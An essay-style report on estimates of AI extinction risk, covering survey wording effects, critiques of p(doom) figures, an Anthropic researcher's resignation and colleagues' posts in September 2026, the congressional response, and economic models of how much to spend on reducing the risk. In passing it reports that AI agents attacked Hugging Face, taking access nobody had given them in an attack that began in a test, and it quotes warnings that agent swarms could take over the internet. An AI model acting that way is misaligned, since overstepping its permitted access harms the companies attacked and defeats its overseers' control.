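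FRI changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show whether the format or the examples caused the difference. Both probably mattered. People answering in percentages tend to think of whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1. The example of a newborn's 1-in-10-million chance of becoming president showed respondents how to express a much smaller probability. Many respondents may have meant only "possible but very unlikely" and chosen a number that expressed that on the form they were given.

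Another survey of Americans fits this reading. The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked about extinction from AI by 2100 and found that the most common answer was about 1%, although the median was about 15%. Three surveys of the American public have therefore produced medians of 15%, 2% and 0.000003% for the same event by the same date. An official would learn almost nothing from any one of them about how much AI risk the public perceives.

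The effect should be smaller for experts and superforecasters, because they have thought more about the subject and are used to probabilities. FRI's staff expected this but had not tested it on people in the tournament, and even a smaller effect could change the participants' estimates a lot. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' 3% by a factor of only 100, their answer would be about 1 in 3,300. The tournament's background material on AI also gave the experts seven earlier estimates to refer to, four of which were exactly 5%.

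### The argument against using these numbers in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against these estimates in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments restricting people based on a forecast, because they argue that a government owes those people a justification they could not reasonably reject. They accept forecasting as research, and companies using forecasts for their own decisions. They identify three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and argue that all three fail.

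Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe by induction requires similar past cases. People have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. None of these indicates whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

Deducing the odds of a catastrophe requires a trusted model, like the physics of asteroid impacts. Some researchers have estimated when advanced AI will arrive by assuming that it needs as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were sound, it wouldn't show whether people could control the AI. How to model the risk was still unsettled in 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues) listed open questions on the subject.

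That leaves judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in FRI's tournament had written down, and found the kind of speculation about superintelligence that anyone might offer. A forecaster who can't explain an estimate could still point to a good record. They argue that this fails too, with a thought experiment about two forecasters. One always knows the true probability of an event. The other is just as good but never says less than 1%. The usual scores would barely separate them. With a logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, the calculation runs roughly as follows, where ε is the 1% floor and N is the number of forecasts:

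Average advantage of the better forecaster ≈ ε²

Random variation in the average score ≈ √(0.1 ÷ N)

The advantage can be detected only when it exceeds the random variation, which requires N, the number of forecasts, to be around 1 ÷ ε⁴, or 100 million. With the squared-error score that the 2011 tournament used, N must be about a trillion.

These numbers depend on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and 99% of the questions concern events more likely than 1%, on which they never disagree. If both answered the same questions, all about events rarer than 1%, about a thousand questions would usually be enough to tell them apart. If the events really had one-in-a-million odds, a few hundred questions would expose a forecaster who kept saying 1%, because about one in a hundred of the events would have happened if those forecasts were right. Researchers could therefore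 detect a habit of exaggerating rare dangers if they collected enough questions about rare events. But they couldn't show that skill at forecasting earthquakes and coups carries over to superintelligence, so this part of the argument rests mostly on the lack of similar cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected later forecasts to move towards published medians, narrowing the range without any new evidence. There is a similar narrowing among Kauk's models, where those released since March 2026 agree with each other more closely than older ones do but have the same average.

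### Replies

A former FRI staff member now at the forecasting site Metaculus replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves discuss policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and readers will disagree about whether that means one in a thousand or one in a billion. People can also use numbers to follow a danger as it develops. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and about 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion.

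The invasion of Ukraine is a good example of why forecasts help. It is a weak answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, though, because forecasters could draw on many earlier invasions and count tanks in satellite images, and everyone found out within months who was right.

The reply made a better point about consistency, though the numbers in its own example were inconsistent. In the example, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack at 1%, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk puts the chance of extinction at no less than one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's stated estimate. Stating odds as numbers can make such inconsistencies visible even when no one can check the odds against the world. Nobody could have caught this one if the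 sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

Another objection is that a government can't avoid the question by declining to answer it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, when engineers also had no large trials to draw on. It argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to use rough probabilities because they have nothing better.

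A refusal does imply something about the odds, but less than people sometimes claim. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, and that a government would accept its cost in order to save 10,000 lives. The precaution is worthwhile if:

½ × p × 800,000,000 > 10,000

This holds whenever p, the chance of the catastrophe, is above 1 in 40,000. A government that turns the precaution down may therefore believe that the risk is lower than that. It may also doubt that the precaution would work, or reject this way of deciding. Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that the precaution wouldn't work, because they think restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. But that is also a forecast, with the same difficulties they find in other people's forecasts. A commenter on their essay made this point, and added that governments should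 look for policies that also help if the risk turns out to be high.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no published figure should count for much by itself. A minister who banned a model because the experts' median was 2% could not explain why it wasn't 0.02%. They are less convincing when they put the whole burden of proof on those who want restrictions. A state that lets companies build a possibly lethal technology also exposes people to a risk they could reasonably reject. If the risk is as uncertain as Narayanan and Kapoor say, neither restricting the technology nor permitting it has a justification that everyone must accept, and officials will have to defend their choice on other grounds.

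Narrower questions may produce better estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. These figures are still judgements, but epidemics have happened before, researchers can test the models for the abilities in question, and a government could explain to a sceptic why it was worried.

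### Whether AI models make the numbers more legitimate

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters should explain their process and evidence. AIRO partly does this by having its models supply reasons and sources every week, which is more than most survey respondents provide. The models are also not subject to self-selection into AI safety careers or social pressure to give a high p(doom). FRI reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on FRI's own benchmark of forecasting questions.

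But matching the superforecasters is of limited help here, because FRI could not tell from accuracy on short-run questions whose long-run estimates to believe. A model's written rationale may also not reflect how it produced its number. The influences that shape human forecasts affect models too, because models learn from what people write, and AIRO's models can look up expert surveys while forecasting. If experts in turn start to consult AIRO, the two sets of forecasts could converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

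A government's risk estimate would also depend on which model it chose. Opus 5's estimate for 2050 was a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's. All four of AIRO's first models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the systems whose dangers the models were estimating. Either company could shift its models' answers through training, even unintentionally, and could have reasons to want them lower or higher. People who resent an AI company's researchers for putting odds on their deaths are unlikely to object less when the odds come from the company's model.

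A government could still use such forecasts honestly by treating them like a memo from an adviser. Officials would check the sources that the models cite, ask why one model's figure is five times another's, and defend any decision with the evidence they found. Citizens could then dispute that evidence, which they can't do if they are given only a median of 6%.

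## The extinction percentages published by AI researchers in September 2026

The best-known estimate of AI risk in 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who posted it on the social network X in September in reply to a colleague who had just resigned. At Anthropic, Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research into making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of making a large AI model. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) also quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the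 press but admit in private that they are afraid.

Hubinger soon replied that Coxon was right and wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

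The number changed as people repeated it. News reports credited it to Hubinger alone, but Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, credited it to Coxon as well. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly and then moved the deadline to 2030. That makes the claim much more alarming. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years means a yearly risk of:

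1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1%

A 10% chance by the end of 2030, a little over four years away, means about 2.4% a year.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Siegler (2026) noted in *AI's "No Fate" Future* that an employee leaving Google DeepMind had posted a similar warning within a week.

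Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon resigned after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. His post was harsher and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that he had published no documents, named no dangerous project and proposed no law.

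Hubinger and Marks said under their own names, while working at Anthropic, that there is a real chance of extinction. The posts are therefore good evidence that some people who build AI believe this, but weak evidence that they are right.

### What other AI leaders have said

Hubinger's figure was not unusual for the industry. Scribner and Shendruk collected these estimates of p(doom):

| Person | Position | Stated chance |
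|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Above 0% |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla | 10–30% |
| Dan Hendrycks | Director of the Center for AI Safety | Above 80% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Above 95% |
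| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety scientist | 99.99% |

Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, gave no figure but thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Ranking these people by how worried they are would be a mistake, because p(doom) has no agreed definition and neither list gives deadlines. Hubinger named both an event and a deadline, as Philip Tetlock asks forecasters to do. His figure is also high compared with expert panels' forecasts. LEAP's experts gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave more than five times those odds to a worse disaster in less than half the time.

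Precision doesn't make his estimate easy to check, because he also thinks survival is the likelier outcome. Compare him with a sceptic who puts the chance at 1%. If people are still alive in September 2036, the evidence will favour the sceptic by a ratio of only:

0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1

The table is also relevant to Coxon's claim about what executives admit in private. If he is right, some people keep their estimates private because they are afraid of sounding foolish, which is a different reason from moral offence or fear of lawsuits. But Amodei and Musk had already given alarming figures in public, and one former employee's account isn't enough to establish how much higher the private figures are, if they are higher at all.

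### "A hunch with a percent sign"

Shendruk argued that a p(doom) figure like Hubinger's rests on the speaker's reputation, because nobody has measured or calculated anything, and that averaging many such figures only produces another baseless number. She drew partly on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that forecasters of extinction have no special evidence. Gold accepted that technical people can use subjective probabilities to compare and update their beliefs, but he objected to publishing them to an audience that would mistake them for expert findings. He pointed out that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and that neither Hubinger nor Coxon had ten years of professional experience.

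Hinton gives such figures himself but largely agrees with the critics about the evidence. Harford reports that Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", and also that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

Hubinger labelled his number as a personal opinion, so it is unfair to accuse him of presenting a guess as a measurement. But people can easily drop a label like "I personally think" when they repeat the number. The lack of evidence also counts against low estimates, such as a confident 0.01%, as well as high ones, such as 10%.

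Gold advised people to warn others without making up a probability. Coxon's most quoted words were such a warning, and his post was the most read in the episode, but Forlini criticised him for being vague. "Could kill us all" is true at almost any odds, whereas readers could at least tell from Hubinger's number how worried he was. Gold also wanted people to explain how things could go wrong, which would help more than a warning or a number alone. According to Cantrill, Coxon mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" but did not elaborate.

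Harford asked what the numbers are for. People make predictions to pass the time, attract attention or build a reputation, and only sometimes to make better decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He gave the example of a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether customers would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow knew the chance of extinction was exactly 10% would know that the danger was serious, but not whether to spend its money on guarding biology laboratories, securing power grids or inspecting AI companies.

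### The harm of spreading fear

Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, was more troubled by the panic than by the missing evidence. As a prank in his first year at university, he and some friends told a crowded computer room that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, tore out cables and lost their work a week before final exams. When the pranksters confessed, some people refused to believe them.

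He concludes from this that experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm, because the public has to trust them about technology. He also concludes that fear spreads faster than evidence, and that people eventually start to treat the number of frightened experts as evidence.

The second lesson applies to Marks's remark about senior staff, which doesn't necessarily show that people worry more the more they know. Anthropic's founders set the company up as a more cautious rival to OpenAI, so its senior staff may have been unusually worried from the start. They also talk to each other, so their opinions are not independent.

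The first lesson is harder to apply, because Cantrill knew the virus did not exist, while Hubinger seems to believe what he wrote. A safety researcher who thought there was a 10% chance of everyone dying and kept quiet to avoid a panic would be hiding something the public would want to know.

Cantrill also thinks the belief is wrong, because killing everyone would require action in the physical world, where robots are still limited and AI has only the power that people allow it. The July attack on Hugging Face weakens the last point, because OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them. It does little to weaken the rest, since breaking into a company's computers requires far less than killing everyone.

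He also showed how quickly a listener can apply such a number to their own family. For the parents of a newborn, he wrote, it means a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill their child before middle school. Fewer than 1 in 100 American children die that young from all causes combined. Parents who believed Hubinger would have to think that AI was many times more dangerous to their child than everything else put together. Understandably, some of them would be frightened, and others would be angry with him for saying it.

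### Building it anyway

Other critics were less concerned about whether the number was right than about what Anthropic was doing. The left-wing magazine *Current Affairs* made this complaint in an article titled *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. Newport was angry for the same reason, but he thinks the danger comes from a narrow kind of system: AI agents that work for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He proposed that companies stop developing these agents, and argued that they would lose almost no revenue because most customers use AI for other things.

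This proposal has the advantage that people can support it whatever they think the odds of extinction are. It may be harder to carry out than Newport suggests, because the July attack began in a test, and companies give agents hacking tools in tests partly to find out how dangerous their models are.

Strong evidence for the 10% would answer Gold's objection, but it would make Anthropic's conduct look worse to Newport.

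Stanciuc described the researchers' defence as a trap in which they can see the danger but believe that a less careful competitor will take the lead if they stop. That belief may explain why each company carries on, but it isn't a reason for people outside the companies to accept the risk. Coxon himself held that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

Hinton's experience suggests that people were angrier about the speaker working for an AI company than about the number. On 12 August, less than a month before Hubinger's post, he told CNN that the chance was between 10% and 20%. News of the attack on Hugging Face was already out. Yet Forlini, who reports on AI every day, thought that Coxon's was the first AI warning to become truly mainstream. Hinton no longer works for an AI company, so nobody could accuse him of building what he feared. Another possible explanation is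 that journalists had stopped treating his warnings as news, since he had been giving similar ones since 2023.

### Warnings as advertising

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that extinction warnings can advertise the technology's power. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed. Coxon had expected this reaction and wrote that his post was not a marketing stunt.

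If the warnings were meant as advertising, they did not work well at first. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September, after the leaders of several of the largest companies called for slower development. Altman supported a slowdown and said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. Coxon no longer stood to gain from a rise in Anthropic's value.

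The suspicion is still reasonable in Amodei's case. Olson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that when Amodei agreed with Coxon in television interviews on 13 September, he also mentioned Coxon's remark that Anthropic was the safest company to build the technology. A warning can be sincere and also good for business. The speaker's motive is a reason to look for other evidence, but it isn't evidence of how likely extinction is.

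### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic had no immediate comment for the Associated Press. Amodei endorsed Coxon's warning and proposed a plan, rather than distancing the company from Hubinger's post as Christie Whitman had distanced the EPA from its discount for older lives. Anthropic still had not published an official probability of extinction, and the only figures were personal ones from Amodei and Hubinger.

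Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He did not cite the resignation or the percentage as reasons. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no odds for this, but readers will be able to judge his warning in a way they can't judge Hubinger's, because the date is near and people would survive the event.

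His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this straight away.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because some forms of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems.
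3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei did not propose to stop training new models. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thought even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

Olson found this far too weak. If Amodei really agreed with Coxon, she argued, he would stop the most dangerous research, especially on agents that build their own successors. In 1974 leading biologists agreed to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments over safety fears. Olson also doubted that stopping would ruin Anthropic, since many businesses want cheaper models for specific tasks and haven't yet worked out how to use the ones they have.

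Her argument from consistency is a good one. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing would close it, not open it more slowly. Amodei's usual answer is that if Anthropic stopped, the technology would end up in the hands of authoritarian governments. To make that case, he would need to show that the risk is higher if Anthropic stops than if it continues. Hubinger's 10% does not help with this comparison, because it is a single figure for AI as a whole.

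### The reaction in Washington

Politicians of both parties responded within days. On 9 September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that the Democratic senator Mark Kelly said Washington "needs to wake up". Ted Cruz, a Republican who leads a Senate committee with authority over the Commerce Department, pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks. The Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special House session on AI.

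The administration dismissed the warning. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a Pentagon official called it a "doom loop". President Donald Trump said on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction, and on 14 September he called the fears a "hoax". He also called in to a technology conference to try to calm people, which Siegler thought had the opposite effect.

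Meanwhile, senators were negotiating a "duty of care" for AI developers, under which the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block a model and would override state AI laws. On 23 September, Sanders and his allies went much further with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a seat in the Cabinet (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

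Trump then partly changed his position. In October he set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", but later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by 4 December the task force had given leading developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors. This resembles the first step of Amodei's plan.

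By then, Congress was considering three serious bills on advanced AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest about releases because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The third, the SAFE AI Act, has sponsors from both parties. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the September Senate draft would.

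### Present harms and public worry

Shendruk also complained that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. She cited a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including a self-driving car that hit a child and a scam that used faked videos of Canada's prime minister to cheat an 86-year-old woman out of nearly $1 million. Harford worried that people were forgetting other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

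In the week after the posts, Siegler wrote that the warnings made the arguments about data centres look trivial, and that this was good news for the AI companies. But Forlini thought people had taken Coxon seriously partly because they were already worried about data centres and jobs. If so, the two kinds of worry may strengthen each other. The database doesn't settle the question, because it counts harms and doesn't measure how much attention people pay to them.

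Shendruk's argument also requires a clearer distinction between present harms and extinction than existed in September. The attack on Hugging Face was a present harm, and it was one of the main reasons people found the more distant danger believable. A duty of care against harm could cover a scam or a break-in as well as a catastrophe. The proposals in Congress give little sign that talk of extinction pushed practical safety rules aside, though it may well have pushed other AI stories off the front pages for a week or two.

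Many Americans took the danger seriously despite the ridicule. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, reported by Our World in Data, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly.

These answers don't show that people believed Hubinger's figure or approved of his posting it. Someone can be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction, which was the most common estimate when Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans. The polls also don't show that Coxon and Hubinger changed anyone's mind, since many people were worried before September. Solnit observed that a lot of people deeply distrust everyone in the AI industry, especially its leaders. People can feel that distrust and still share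 the industry's fears, because thinking AI is dangerous gives them more reason to care who controls it.

### The percentage, the resignation and the hacks

People ridiculed Hubinger's number, and a wave of political action followed it, but the ridicule and the action had largely different causes. Shendruk, Gold and Harford criticized the percentage, while the people who took political action mostly gave other reasons for acting.

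In his statement on 9 September, Sanders wrote that even the people building AI admit it could endanger humanity's future, the Associated Press reported. The statement did not mention the odds. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face and the speed of progress. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, backed the warning and said recent progress had persuaded him that there was a meaningful risk.

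Gowers began to think harder about extinction because the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had asked him to advise a new AI safety institute, and Gowers decided he ought to find out how worried to be. He had avoided the subject because he feared it would impose moral duties on him. He wrote that if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he was not sure he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance. He had already taken up the question when the sudden public interest in September made him start his essay again.

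The Senate's work had probably also begun before the resignation. On the morning of 10 September, Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. They are unlikely to have written and agreed on one in the two days between Coxon's post and that report.

Earlier events help separate the causes, though only roughly. Staff had resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic over safety in previous years, before any AI agents were known to have attacked outside companies, but none had reached as large an audience as the insider who resigned in September. When the two companies disclosed that summer that their models had broken into real computer systems, the news caused a stir and the companies paused some of their tests. Hinton gave his 10% to 20% in August, after the attack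 on Hugging Face, without causing an uproar. In September, the insider's colleagues confirmed his fears, and the public had a recent example of AI agents out of control. OpenAI's head of research also published his concerns that week, so this list of causes is incomplete.

The hacks probably made the warning believable, and the insiders' admission made it newsworthy. The percentage seems less likely to have caused much of the political effect, since Hinton's similar figure had so little. But it gave journalists a short way to convey how serious the fear was, and Reuters quoted it in its report on the lawmakers. If Hubinger had written only that Coxon was right, Sanders could have made the same statement, but Shendruk and Gold would have had much less to object to.

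## Putting a money value on AI catastrophe

The researchers who stated odds of extinction in September 2026 did not say what avoiding it would be worth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones had already tried to work that out. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, began with the value of a statistical life (VSL) that US agencies use, about $10 million, and a 1% risk that AI kills everyone:

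1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person

For 340 million Americans that comes to $34 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

Jones compared this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to limit it, mostly by staying at home and closing businesses. He reasoned that if they would do that for a 0.3% risk of death, they should be willing to pay a lot to avoid a 1% risk. He granted that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

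### What the VSL leaves out

Economists measure the value of a statistical life (VSL) using job risks of 1 in 10,000. A 1% risk is a hundred times larger, and multiplying it by the VSL gives $100,000 a person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. At Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10%, the same calculation gives $1 million a person, which most people could not pay.

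Workplace deaths are also mostly independent of each other. When one worker in 10,000 dies, the other 9,999 go on living, and so do the worker's children. Buying a smoke detector doesn't show what someone would pay to prevent the death of everyone they know. Jones (2023) acknowledged a version of this problem in *The A.I. Dilemma*. His models treat the death of 10% of the population as equal to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's own risk is the same. Many people think the second is worse, and if they are right, his models overstate how much risk is acceptable.

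The $34 trillion also leaves out everyone not yet born. When Jones added one future generation, the same size as the present one, he tripled the value of avoiding extinction. Adding every generation that might live would make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments can't base policy on that conclusion, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future people.

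The probability of extinction from AI is more uncertain than the value of a life. Jones considered values from $5 million to $15 million per life, a threefold range. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. At $10 million a life, the expected loss per person is $38,000 if the probability is 0.38% and $1.2 million if it is 12%.

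### How much to spend

A large risk doesn't justify spending money on precautions that fail, so Jones also needed to know how well the spending would work. His rule for the best share of income to spend, s, is:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is roughly 180 years' worth. With what he considered cautious figures, Jones got:

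0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

He then built a fuller model. In its main version, he assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, that half of the 1% risk can't be removed at any price, that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the rest, and that people care only about their own lives. Under these assumptions, it is optimal to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

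Because the inputs were so uncertain, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values, including risks from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending reduced it too little.

These recommendations are too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. At a VSL of $10 million, removing all the removable risk, half a percentage point, is worth $50,000 a person. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and remove only a third of a percentage point, worth $33,000. The recommendations are probably too high because the model's first period lasts ten years, but the model counts only one year of the consumption people give up.

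If the model counted all ten years, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk would be zero, because even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. The best amount would be about 8% for a 5% risk, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and the published 15.8% for a 10% risk.

The simpler rule has the same flaw. Spread over ten years, its 1.8% becomes 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $56 billion. It still gives a positive amount because it assumes that the first precautions are very cheap for what they achieve, whereas in the fuller model early spending works only a little better than later spending. So for a risk of around 1%, the case for spending depends mainly on whether cheap and effective precautions exist, which a better figure for the value of life would not settle.

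In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". The article put the figure at 1% of GDP or more, over $310 billion a year. That could still be right if the risk is several per cent, or if the first few billion dollars would do a lot of good. Jones also suggested taxing the chips that run AI, which would raise the money from the industry that creates the risk.

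### How much risk to accept for growth

In his 2023 paper, Jones had asked the opposite question: how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the wealth that AI might bring? He supposed that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a fixed chance of killing everyone in each year of use. People should keep using it as long as:

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

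Jones valued a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the $40,000 he used for a year's consumption. Multiplying a yearly risk of 1% by six gives 6%, which is less than the 10% growth, so people should go on. A risk of 2% gives 12%, so they should stop at once. Jones described both risks as "completely made up", but the choice between them determines whether people should go on or stop.

As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so at some point they should stop. With a 1% yearly risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six. If each doubling of income always adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should carry on for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off, as economists often assume, they should stop after about four and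 a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

Jones also calculated the largest one-off risk worth taking to raise growth permanently from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value and whether AI also helps people live longer.

| How quickly extra income loses its value | Faster growth only | Faster growth, and life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years |
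|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the second row, even unlimited wealth would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Longer life raises it far more because it offsets the risk of death directly. Anyone who thinks AI will mainly make people richer should therefore accept much less risk than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

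The comparison also depends on what would happen without AI. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* to let the economy keep growing without advanced AI, and found that this weakened the case for accepting a high risk. He also considered pausing to make AI safer before using it, an option Jones had left out.

### Deaths from AI against deaths from delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* was an early study of the danger, compared the deaths AI might cause with the deaths it might prevent, without putting a money value on either. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) pointed out that 170,000 people die every day, mostly from causes that a superintelligent AI might learn to prevent. That is about 62 million people a year, roughly the expected number of deaths from a 0.75% chance of human extinction.

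His simplest model compares life expectancies. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately carries a risk x of killing everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

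This is true for any x below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

Bostrom then allowed for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Each year of delay, about 2.5% of the people now alive die and miss the chance of a much longer life. In return, safety research lowers the risk for everyone else. In the basic version of this model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

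(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year (k ≈ 0.05), people should wait about nine years and launch at a 32% risk of killing everyone. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but the deaths during that year would roughly offset that benefit.

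He then added other considerations, such as people caring less about the distant future or valuing their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, which usually lengthen the wait. He also expected safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

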